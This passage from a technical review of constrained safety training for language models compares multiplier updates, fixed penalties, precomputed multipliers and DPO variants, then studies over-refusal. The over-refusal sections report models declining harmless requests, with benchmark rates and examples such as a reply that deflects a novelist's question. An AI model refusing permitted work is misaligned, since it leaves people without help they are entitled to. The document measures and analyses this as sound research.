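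*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the integral in PID control grows very quickly if the constraint is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a moving average of violations. But once the model meets its budget exactly, the average fades to zero and so does λ, so the controller can hold λ above zero only if some violation remains. In the door-lock example, with proportional and integral gains that add up to 1, the average cost would settle at about 0.31 when the budget is 0. A cap avoids runaway growth without this side effect, provided it is above the multiplier that the budget requires.

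### Correcting λ with a prediction

The optimistic primal-dual method attacks the swings by predicting the next step. In its full form, it first takes a trial step for both the policy and λ, then uses the results to make the real update. For language models, the researchers used a cheaper version that leaves PPO as it is and changes only the update of λ. If $g_t$ is the current gradient for λ, the update uses

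$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})$$

The method assumes that the latest change in the gradient will happen again. If the violation has just fallen from 3 to 2, it updates as though the violation were already 1.

This is close to PID control. With the additive update, these steps add up to the learning rate times the sum of all violations, plus the learning rate times the latest one, which is a controller with equal integral and proportional gains and no derivative term. The language-model version updates the logarithm of λ, so the match there is only approximate. In the two-answer example, correcting λ alone turns swings that grow by 2% per step into swings that shrink by about 1.3%.

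The researchers tested this version on Alpaca-7B with the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. It met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended up less safe. But they deliberately chose settings that would make the ordinary method unstable. The learning rate for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's. At 0.5, a 2-point violation takes λ from 1 to 2.7 in one update and past 40 in the next. The test shows that the correction can fix a badly tuned run, but a comparison at Safe RLHF's own settings would be better evidence of whether developers need it.

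### What the convergence theorem assumes

Ordinary primal-dual methods generally guarantee that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the best one, even if λ and the policy circle the solution and no single policy approaches it. This guarantee is of little use to a developer who releases the last model. The optimistic method's main theorem covers that model, showing that its distance from the best policy, plus the squared error in λ, stays below a limit that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step.

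The theorem has three main conditions:

- Some policy must meet every constraint with room to spare. RePO's constraint fails this condition.
- All scores must have a known limit.
- The starting model must give every possible answer at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$.

The theorem also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer directly. A real language model changes its probabilities only through shared weights, and for that case the researchers prove a weaker result, in which the last policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best one. The size of the neighbourhood depends on an error term that includes

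$$\frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}\left(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in each update of the weights. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most one in a billion. This part of the bound then multiplies $\epsilon$ by about $10^{18}$, and a typical answer is far longer than two tokens. The guarantee therefore has no practical force for a language model unless the updates are almost perfectly exact.

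Another weak point in the proof is its assumption that a model able to represent two policies can also represent any blend of their probabilities. This doesn't follow from the researchers' assumption that weights can be blended, because averaging a network's weights doesn't average its output probabilities. The language-model experiment also used PPO and corrected only λ, so it did not test the exact algorithm in the theorem. The theorem gives a good reason to expect smaller swings, but it can't guarantee how a trained model will behave.

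*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence for a broader family of two-player problems that includes constrained training. But its result for alternating updates requires the second player's objective to curve downwards, with a clear peak. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the penalty is a straight line in λ, so it has no peak unless λ is capped. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² would add the required curve, but would also make training settle slightly over budget, as the moving average does.

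### Tuned and automatic multipliers on robot tasks

We have to look outside language models for a large test of how well automatic updates work. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on eight tasks. Four tasks required navigating around hazards, and four required running as fast as possible under a speed limit. For each task, the researchers first trained with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits with two automatic methods, the additive update and a PID controller.

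The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, based on averages over ten runs.

| Method | Met the cost limit | Highest reward among methods that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed λ | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Additive update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID controller | 9 of 16 | 6 |

(In the remaining case, all three methods missed the limit.)

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that changing only the cost limit can change the ranking. The additive update met the limit most often, but several of the misses were tiny, such as an average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25. The researchers tried only one setting for the PID controller, with no derivative term, so it might have done better with others.

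The tuned multiplier's poor results are surprising, because in theory the right fixed value solves the whole problem. Part of the reason is that the researchers read the value from a smoothed curve. On one navigation task, the chosen λ produced an average cost of 4.75, far below the limit of 25. Results also varied widely between runs. On one running task with a limit of 400, the fixed λ gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so individual runs could exceed the limit even though the average did not. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Dai and colleagues took a similar approach when they lowered their budget to −3.

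These results may not carry over to language models. The simulator supplied the robots' costs directly, so there was no learned scorer that could be wrong. Each run also collected 1,750 batches of experience, compared with perhaps 125 in a round of Safe RLHF, so an automatic multiplier had far more time to settle. The best λ differed greatly from task to task, so settings tuned on one language model may not suit another.

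### Which model sizes have researchers tested?

The experiments on cost constraints in language models and vision-language models have mostly used small models.

| Method or study | Parameters in the trained model |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 7 billion |
| Safe RLHF-V | 7 billion (three models) |
| Optimistic primal-dual | 7 billion |
| RePO | 3 and 7 billion |
| HC-RLHF | 1.5 and 3 billion |
| RAD | 3 billion |
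| Constrained GRPO | 1.5, 3 and 7 billion |
| Han | 2 and 8 billion |

Dai and colleagues chose a seven-billion-parameter model partly because its size made the full procedure practical. Their reward and cost models were as large as the policy. By default, the training script initializes the critics from those models, which makes the critics the same size too. With six networks of equal size, training a 70-billion-parameter model would require holding 420 billion parameters in memory. Smaller reward and cost models, or a method without critics, would reduce that.

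Han's eight-billion-parameter model, the largest in the table, gives a hint of what may change with scale. It already met its harm budget before training. When Han corrected the scorer's probabilities, the multipliers stayed inactive, as they should when the budget is already met. With uncorrected probabilities, harmful answers rose from 3.7% to 4.7%, probably because the scorer overstates refusals, which would have pushed the model to refuse less. The increase was only about ten answers on a test of roughly 1,000 prompts. Han's statistical test suggests that the increase isn't just due to chance in the choice of prompts, but the test doesn't account for differences between training runs, which were often larger than one percentage point for the smaller model.

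For a model that already meets its budget, the main risk is that the multiplier λ affects training when it shouldn't. Safe RLHF's logarithmic update makes this more likely because λ starts at 0.5 or 1 and can approach zero but never reach it. If a model began 10 points under budget and stayed there, λ would take about 10 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 at the first round's learning rate, and would still be about 0.07 after 125 updates. With an additive update at the same learning rate, λ would reach zero in 10 updates and stay there.

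## Can a fixed penalty or a precomputed multiplier replace the adaptive one?

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier, λ, by trial and error, and a round of training may end before λ reaches the right value. CS-RLHF avoids this search by fixing λ at a high value and applying the penalty only while the model is over budget. One-shot dualization avoids it by calculating λ from the starting model's answers before training begins.

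### A penalty that switches off under budget

Pandit and colleagues train CS-RLHF to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-b\big)$$

and add the usual KL penalty. The maximum applies to the average cost, whereas RePO applies it to each answer. Safe answers can therefore still offset harmful ones, though only to a limited extent, because the CS-RLHF classifier never gives a cost below zero.

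Their main theorem limits how far the best policy under this objective can exceed the budget. Call that policy $\hat\pi$ and its excess cost $v$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty, $\hat\pi$ can come out ahead only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]-\lambda v\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$$

So $\lambda v$ is at most the difference between the two average rewards. If all rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, that difference is at most $2R_{\max}$, which gives

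$$v\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

Keeping the excess below $\varepsilon$ requires a λ of at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues give half that value, $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, because their proof assumes that $\pi^*$ has an average reward of at least zero, which their stated reward range does not guarantee.

A small example shows that the difference matters. Let $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the budget be 0, so the formula gives $\lambda = 10$. Suppose the harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 0.19, and the safe answer has reward −1 and cost 0. Always giving the harmful answer scores 1 − 10 × 0.19 = −0.9, which beats the safe answer's −1. The best policy therefore exceeds the budget by 0.19, almost twice the promised limit of 0.1.

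The theorem holds if λ is doubled, but the bound is still too loose to be useful. Pandit and colleagues list a λ of 20 and appear to clip reward scores at 50. With those values the bound allows an excess of up to 5, while their classifier's cost cannot exceed 1. The KL penalty loosens the bound further, because $\hat\pi$ may also gain by staying closer to the starting model than $\pi^*$ does.

A standard result about exact penalties gives a much better reason to expect the method to work. At the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, no policy scores higher on the Lagrangian than $\pi^*$. If the fixed $\lambda$ is larger than $\lambda^*$, every policy over budget is penalized more than it would be under that Lagrangian, so it scores lower than $\pi^*$. The best policy is then $\pi^*$, which stays within budget.

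In the door-lock example, λ\* is about 0.37, so a fixed penalty of 20 gives the same mixture as the ordinary budget of zero. A weighted sum with a weight of 20 would produce a refusal almost every time. In theory, developers who use this penalty only have to guess a value above λ\*.

### Near the budget

That guarantee applies to the best policy, which training still has to find. At each update, CS-RLHF computes the average cost of the current batch. If the average is over budget, it applies the cost term at full weight. Otherwise, it gives the term no weight.

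Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. With a fixed penalty of λ = 20, its combined signal is −39 when the batch is over budget and +1 when it is under. With the correct multiplier of 0.37, the signal would be a steady 0.26. To produce the same average, the fixed penalty would have to apply in about one update in 54. The model would then drift towards higher reward for many updates before a single large correction. PPO's clip and a low learning rate soften these corrections, but the fixed penalty still replaces gradual swings in λ with jumps between 0 and 20, so it doesn't remove oscillation as Pandit and colleagues suggest it does.

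In the listed settings, each processor handles four prompts at a time and generates one answer to each. With a budget of 10%, one clearly harmful answer among the four puts the batch over budget. If the code checks each processor's batch separately, nearly every harmful answer triggers the full penalty, even when the model's overall rate of harmful answers is well under 10%. The method would then behave much more like RePO than its formula suggests.

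It is also unclear whether the code used the training loss as printed. The printed loss adds the cost term where it should subtract it, which would make the model more harmful whenever it was over budget. An earlier formula in the same paper has the right sign, so this is probably a typo.

The listed budgets, −0.4 and −0.5, are harder to explain because the classifier's cost lies between 0 and 1. Taken literally, they would put every batch over budget, and CS-RLHF would be training on a weighted sum with a weight of 20 on the cost. The effect would be less extreme than in the door-lock example because a classifier's scores flatten out. Lowering the cost from 0.95 to 0.05 would add 18 points, compared with only 0.8 for lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01.

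### How CS-RLHF compares with Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each of the four combinations of penalty and cost model to separate their effects. The table shows the share of answers that people judged safe.

| Prompts and cost model | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Own prompts, Safe RLHF's cost model | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Own prompts, CS-RLHF classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |
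| JailbreakBench, Safe RLHF's cost model | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| JailbreakBench, CS-RLHF classifier | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty did better in all four comparisons, and by more when the CS-RLHF classifier supplied the cost. Scores from WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, showed a similar pattern on JailbreakBench. With the CS-RLHF classifier, the fixed penalty also raised the share of answers that were both safe and helpful, from 65.6% to 90.3% on the researchers' own prompts and from 64.5% to 85.5% on JailbreakBench.

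This is the best evidence for the fixed penalty, but the improvement may have come from the penalty's size. A weight of 20 is far above Safe RLHF's starting values for λ. The same weight also has a different effect with each of the two cost models, because one outputs a probability and the other can output any number.

A separate test of λ by Pandit and colleagues has the same problem. They compared an adaptive multiplier that ranged from 3 to 10 with a fixed one of 30. The adaptive multiplier brought only about half of the previously unsafe jailbreak answers below the classifier's boundary of 0.5. The fixed one brought every answer below it but made many much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the instability of adaptive multipliers, but the fixed value was three times the highest adaptive one. A fixed λ of 10, or an adaptive λ allowed to reach 30, would have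 made a fairer comparison.

The loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 is consistent with a penalty that stayed on for most of training. If the penalty had switched off once the model met its budget, a larger λ should have reduced helpfulness only slightly.

People also compared the full CS-RLHF model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. According to the abstract, they preferred CS-RLHF about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The detailed results, which count ties as half a win, are 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The two methods used different penalties and different cost models, so this comparison can't show which difference made people prefer CS-RLHF.

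### Calculating the multiplier in advance

The second alternative relies on the KL penalty. With that penalty, the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ for any fixed λ has the exponential form used in the door-lock example. If $Z(x)$ is the number that the formula divides by to make the probabilities add up to one, taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

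The average of the left side is the KL charge in the Lagrangian. Subtracting it from the average of $R-\lambda C$ cancels the scores and leaves only $\beta\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is an average over the starting model's answers, the whole Lagrangian becomes

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]+\lambda b$$

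This is the dual function. The trained policy no longer appears in it, so λ is the only unknown, and the correct multiplier is the λ of zero or more that makes $g$ smallest. Differentiating gives the slope:

$$g'(\lambda)=b-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C]$$

The slope of $g$ is the budget minus the average cost. It is negative while $\pi_\lambda$ is over budget, so raising λ lowers $g$, and it reaches zero when the average cost equals the budget. If the slope is already positive at λ = 0, the model meets the budget without any penalty. The slope never falls as λ rises, because its derivative is the variance of the cost divided by β, which can't be negative. So $g$ is convex, and a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

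For the door-lock question, with β = 1 and a budget of 0, the function is

$$g(\lambda)=\log\frac{e^{2-3\lambda}+e^{1+\lambda}+e^{-1+3\lambda}}{3}$$

| λ | g(λ) | Average cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.250 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.950 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.375 | 0.915 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.953 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.619 | −1.88 | 1.88 |

Repeatedly halving the search range from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, which is within 0.005 of the answer. None of these steps requires training.

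### Does the calculated multiplier work after training?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turn this calculation into a training method. They sample answers from the starting model and score each one for reward and cost. For any λ, they estimate the average cost by weighting the sampled answers in proportion to $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$. They can reuse the same samples for any budget. After finding λ, they train the model once on the fixed score $R-\lambda C$.

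The experiments used Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models, and 1,000 prompts with 128 answers to each. The constraint required a minimum safety improvement over the starting model. The multiplier λ was calculated for each of eight targets between −1.4 and 5.4 points, and a model was trained with each λ. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety scores well, and the models came close to meeting their targets. The same cost model produced both the predictions and the final scores, so the results confirm the calculation but don't show that people would find the answers safer.

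The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ settled with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict targets. This is probably because the estimation method can only reweight the sampled answers. If the starting model responds safely to a prompt 1% of the time, a sample of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no safe one, and even a sample of 128 has a 28% chance. The search then raises λ to compensate for the safe answers missing from the sample.

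A small β makes this worse. At β = 0.1, which Huang and colleagues used in some of their tests, an answer gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one whose net score is one point lower, so a few answers can dominate the estimate.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, one-shot dualization gave the best safety at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of Safe RLHF's first-round model. However, its final training step used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO, which Huang and colleagues consider unstable and sensitive to its settings. The advantage over Safe RLHF could therefore come from the optimizer. Developers who want to keep Safe RLHF's training loop would learn more from a test of the calculated λ inside PPO.

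A calculated multiplier also can't adjust if training falls short of the ideal policy or the model learns a kind of harmful answer that the starting model almost never gave. Developers could use the calculated value as the starting point for an adaptive update. This could help Safe RLHF in particular, because its logarithmic update is slow to correct a starting value of λ that is too low.

### Choosing answers without training

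To steer a frozen model, Chittepu and colleagues find λ with a halving search on the same dual function. For each new question, the model writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. This is called best-of-N sampling.

They describe the calculated λ as exact for this use, but best-of-N does not reproduce $\pi_\lambda$. In the door-lock example with four sampled answers, any λ just below 0.25 makes the harmful answer the top choice and gives an average cost of about 2.19. Just above 0.25, the partial answer becomes the top choice and the average cost drops to −0.28, so no value of λ gives an average of exactly 0. Over many different prompts, the average cost changes more smoothly with λ. In experiments on models with three and eight billion parameters, the calculated λ did fall close to the point where the average cost met the budget.

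Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the number of samples grows, but the constants in their bound are very large. Even if reward and cost stay between −1 and 1, the search covers λ from 0 to 1, and β is 1, the bound requires more than 200 million answers per prompt to bring one error term down to 0.1, so the experiments are better evidence that a modest sample is enough.

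On 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, Llama-3.2-3B had a calculated λ of 0.6. According to the Peking University group's combined reward and cost models, raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for only a small gain in harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, versus 0.13 for the learned scorers, so it may have been rating general quality. Safe RLHF had the best balance of the methods tested under both kinds of evaluation. Best-of-N came close to SafeDPO without any training.

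CS-RLHF also has a best-of-N version, which penalizes each answer only for cost above the threshold. When Pandit and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF answers safe, compared with 49 from Safe RLHF. The disadvantage of best-of-N methods is that the model has to write N answers to every question, whereas developers only have to train a model once.

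### Training directly on preferences

The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ also lets developers avoid PPO. DPO inverts the formula, taking an answer's reward to be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Rankings can then train the model directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. But people rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so no ranking by $R-\lambda C$ exists. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) creates one with learned reward and cost models and updates λ between rounds. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* needs neither model. It first trains one language model on helpfulness rankings, then a second on harmlessness rankings, using the first to stand in for the reward. In the door-lock example, the first model would give the mixture for λ = 0. Multiplying its shares by $\exp(-0.37\,C)$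 and rescaling them gives the mixture for the budget of zero.

SafeDPO is simpler still. According to *BSO* (2026), it swaps the two answers in a pair whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, so that training always favors the safe answer. It also adds a margin to these pairs, which *BSO* calls a heuristic. SafeDPO trains only one model, but it has no multiplier that developers can adjust to meet a budget.

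The evidence on how these methods compare with Safe RLHF is mixed. Primal-dual DPO's developers report state-of-the-art results on the PKU-SafeRLHF data and much better performance than SafeDPO. Chittepu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO did. Pandit and colleagues' human comparisons suggest that SACPO, which applies DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety, was safer than Safe RLHF but may have been less helpful. CS-RLHF won 59% of harmlessness comparisons against Safe RLHF and 52% against SACPO. On helpfulness, it won 54% against Safe RLHF and 60% against SACPO.

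## Does the constraint make models refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks risky, as when a model won't explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A cost budget could cause this, because refusing is the easiest way to keep the cost low. Dai and colleagues wanted a model that was "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", and argued that an adaptive multiplier would keep training from putting too much weight on safety.

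### Measuring over-refusal

Most tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest also includes harmful prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench (2024) does the same with 80,000 prompts, a harder set of about 1,000, and a separate toxic set. MOSSBench tests models that take images. Its harmless requests look risky, and its contrast set adds explicit malice to similar scenes, so the model should refuse.

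Refusal rates depend heavily on the test. *FalseReject* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark and compared eight models from 2024 on several tests.

| Refusals of harmless prompts | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 12% | 6% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18% | 23% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 1% | 18% |

Ordinary users encounter refusals much less often than the hardest of these tests suggest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of the prompts, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Beam was fairly reluctant to answer harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it did not show the same reluctance on everyday prompts.

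Safer models do not always refuse more harmless requests. In *OR-Bench*, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so for most models, greater safety seemed to come with more over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such link among 72 models that received instructions for a care robot. The correlation between safety violations and over-refusal was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two results may differ because the robot study's harmless instructions were easier to recognize, or because many of its models were newer.

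### One multiplier for every prompt

Safe RLHF applies the same penalty weight, λ, to every prompt. When dangerous prompts raise λ, the larger penalty also affects answers to harmless prompts.

Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to the Python question, an explanation with a reward of 2 and a refusal with a reward of −1. With a KL weight of 1, the formula for the best policy gives these refusal rates:

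| Costs from the cost model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.37 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation −3, refusal −1 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Explanation −3, refusal −3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Explanation −1, refusal −3 | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| Explanation +1, refusal −3 | 5% | 18% | 73% |

The penalty increases refusals only if the cost model scores refusing as safer than answering, and Safe RLHF's cost model may not. Its annotation guide rates a flat refusal as safe but an answer that adds advice or facts as safer, which suggests that the penalty pushes the model toward answering. RePO counts every negative cost as zero, so a safe refusal and a safe answer would receive the same penalty.

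The third row is the worrying case for an average budget, because refusals there also allow more harm elsewhere. Refusing three harmless requests lowers total cost by 6 points, enough to replace one refusal of the door-lock question with full break-in instructions. This exchange reduces total reward, however, because the three refusals lose 9 points and the instructions gain only 3. Refusing the Python question has a higher net score than answering it only when λ exceeds 1.5, the loss in reward divided by the reduction in cost. Below 1.5, refusals still increase because the policy spreads its probability over several answers, but the increase is modest while λ is small.

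Errors about alarming words can produce the last row, in which a harmless explanation gets a positive cost. The effect depends on where the word appears. If "kill" in the question raises the cost of every possible answer equally, including refusals, the differences between answers don't change, and neither does the policy at any given λ. The higher average cost can still push λ up, which then increases refusals on prompts like the one in the third row. A word that appears only in the explanation encourages refusal more directly, because it makes refusing look safer by comparison.

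### When safe answers are not safe enough

A budget below zero can make a model refuse requests even if it never gives a harmful answer. Suppose useful safe answers have a cost of −2 and refusals a cost of −6. A budget of −3 then requires the model to refuse at least a quarter of the time, unless it finds useful answers with a lower cost.

The same budget has no effect on a scale where useful safe answers have a cost of −8, because the model is already well within it. Beaver-v1's answers to ordinary test prompts averaged −12.5 under the first-round cost model, so a budget of −3 on that scale would not have constrained it. But the later rounds used new cost models, whose scores may have been closer to zero, so the budget could have been tighter than this comparison suggests.

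Dai and colleagues say the model was already safe enough by the third round, and that training in that round mostly maintained its safety. On their evaluation prompts, the combined scorers gave answers higher rewards than before and still rated most of them harmless. This is some evidence that the model did not start giving curt refusals, but it would be stronger if the prompts had included ordinary requests that only sound dangerous.

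### Does a falling multiplier prevent over-refusal?

The designers argue that λ shrinks once the model meets its budget, while a fixed weight keeps rewarding extra safety. The third row of the table shows why this could matter. If λ falls from 1 to 0.37, the refusal rate drops from 27% to 9%. With a fixed weight of 5, the model would refuse 99.9% of the time.

However, λ settles at zero only if the model would stay within budget without any penalty. If the model would otherwise exceed the budget by giving harmful answers to dangerous prompts, λ has to stay positive, and some of the pressure on harmless prompts remains. In Safe RLHF, λ also falls slowly when it is small, so a round of training can end before λ gets close to the value where it would settle.

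The multiplier responds only to cost. A model that refuses every request satisfies the constraint, so the reward has to push it back toward answering. This works only if the reward model scores refusals low and the policy still sometimes writes a real answer. Safe RLHF also uses a supervised loss that continues to train the model on ordinary instructions. This probably helps it keep answering everyday requests, but may help less with harmless questions about knives or locks.

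### Were the Beaver models over-cautious?

Dai and colleagues report no refusal rate on harmless prompts for any Beaver model. Their evaluation set mostly tests how a model handles risky requests.

The instructions to GPT-4 discouraged empty refusals. Even when judging harmlessness, GPT-4 had to favour answers that followed the user's instructions, and a safe answer was supposed to add useful information. A model therefore could not easily win by repeating one stock sentence. But a long refusal that offers support can meet these criteria and still be useless to the person who asked. For example, Beaver-v3's reply to the question about the ideal murder weapon refers the user to the local police, mental health professionals and a crisis centre, which would not help a crime novelist.

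In a later test, Pandit and colleagues ran their Safe RLHF baseline on XSTest, and human reviewers counted 221 of its 250 answers to harmless prompts as correct non-refusals. That is an over-refusal rate of about 11.6%, close to the 12% average for the eight models in *FalseReject*. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges, and it is unclear whether the baseline was one of the released Beaver models. Without a figure for Alpaca-7B before training, we also can't tell how many of the 29 failures Safe RLHF caused.

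The test also suggests that errors in the cost model don't always lead to refusals. Safe RLHF's cost model rejected nearly all of the same answers, yet the trained model had answered most of the prompts properly. CS-RLHF, whose classifier makes far fewer keyword errors, had 225 correct non-refusals, only four more than Safe RLHF. It correctly refused 191 of the 200 harmful prompts, compared with 179 for Safe RLHF. If keyword errors were a major cause of over-refusal, replacing the cost model should have made a larger difference. But CS-RLHF also used a large fixed penalty, which may have offset some of the benefit.

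Pandit and colleagues tested all four combinations of penalty and cost model, which helps separate the two. The share of answers that were safe but unhelpful is the share that were safe minus the share that were both safe and helpful.

| Safe but unhelpful answers | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| CS-RLHF classifier | 9.7% | 3.3% |

The better classifier doubled the share of unhelpful answers with the adaptive multiplier but more than halved it with the fixed penalty. Because the prompts include jailbreaks that a model should refuse, these shares don't measure over-refusal. Still, they don't support the idea that either the adaptive multiplier or the keyword-sensitive cost model reliably makes answers less useful.

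### A budget for refusals

Developers concerned about refusals can give them a separate budget and multiplier, as Han did. Han applied the harm penalty only to prompts labelled harmful and the refusal penalty only to prompts labelled harmless. The harm multiplier therefore could not penalize a good answer to the Python question, whereas Safe RLHF's single λ can. Han also did not use the scorer to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, because Han expected a reward based on that judgement to push the model towards refusing everything.

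The model refused 3% of 100 held-out harmless requests from MOSSBench before training, 2% after training with a harm budget of 20%, and 3% with budgets of 10% and 5%. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 40.9% to 53.9% as the budget tightened, so it evidently learned to distinguish the two kinds of request. But with only 100 harmless prompts, an observed refusal rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

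Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests cut harmful answers to 5.0%, about the same as the 4.8% average for Han's best trained version. But the instructed model also refused 25% of the harmless MOSSBench requests, compared with 4% for the trained version.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the model was trained on 200 other requests from the same benchmark. When Han added 300 safe situations from a different benchmark, MSSBench, the overall refusal rate with the safety instruction was 7.3%. This implies about four refusals among the 300 new prompts, or just over 1%, compared with less than 1% for the trained models. So the large advantage on MOSSBench almost disappears on requests unlike those used in training, perhaps because the new requests were easier for both.

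The refusal budget itself did little. With corrected scores, its multiplier ended at zero because the model's refusal rate was already well under 10%. With uncorrected scores, the multiplier rose, but only because the scorer counted other responses as refusals. The low refusal rate more likely came from the rest of the training. Most of the training prompts were harmless, and on those the main reward favoured useful answers and directly penalized refusals.

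Over three runs, models trained with ordinary GRPO and no budget refused 1.3% of the harmless requests, while models trained with the corrected budgets refused 4.0%. Even when inflated scores drove both multipliers to their cap of 10, the refusal rate in one run reached only 5%. A large harm multiplier doesn't have to cause widespread over-refusal if training also rewards the model for answering harmless prompts.

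### Rule-based rewards

Developers can also attack over-refusal without any constraint. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most human safety rankings with explicit rules. Each prompt falls into a category that calls for a full answer, a brief refusal or, for example when someone mentions self-harm, a more sympathetic one. A language model then grades simple statements about the answer, such as "contains an apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". The total reward is

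$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and each $\phi_i$ is a feature such as the probability that one of the statements is true. To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four answers of differing quality to each prompt and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. For a harmless prompt, a refusal has to rank below a proper answer. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

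This is a weighted sum with many small terms and no budget or adaptive multiplier. Members of the research team compared three models without knowing which had written each answer.

| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rules scored 2.7 percentage points lower on safety than the model trained on human safety data, but its rate of needless refusals was 12.3 points lower. The difference in refusals was smaller on the 198 XSTest prompts that fitted OpenAI's policy, where the rule-trained model answered 99.5% and the human-data model 95.5%. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, an automated grader found 96.0% of the rule-trained model's answers free of disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the human-data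 model. A developer might accept more unsafe answers in exchange for fewer needless refusals when the harm involves insults, but not when it involves weapons.

Rules also depend on putting each prompt in the right category. In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. This training focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether to refuse the request. The model can then give general information about a sensitive subject and leave out the dangerous details, like the safe partial answer to the door-lock question.

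### Rewarding dangerous thoughts but safe answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they could in principle work out whether a suspicious request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety-trained models often use this reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they would have made anyway. To correct this, Kim and Kumar reward the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe answer.

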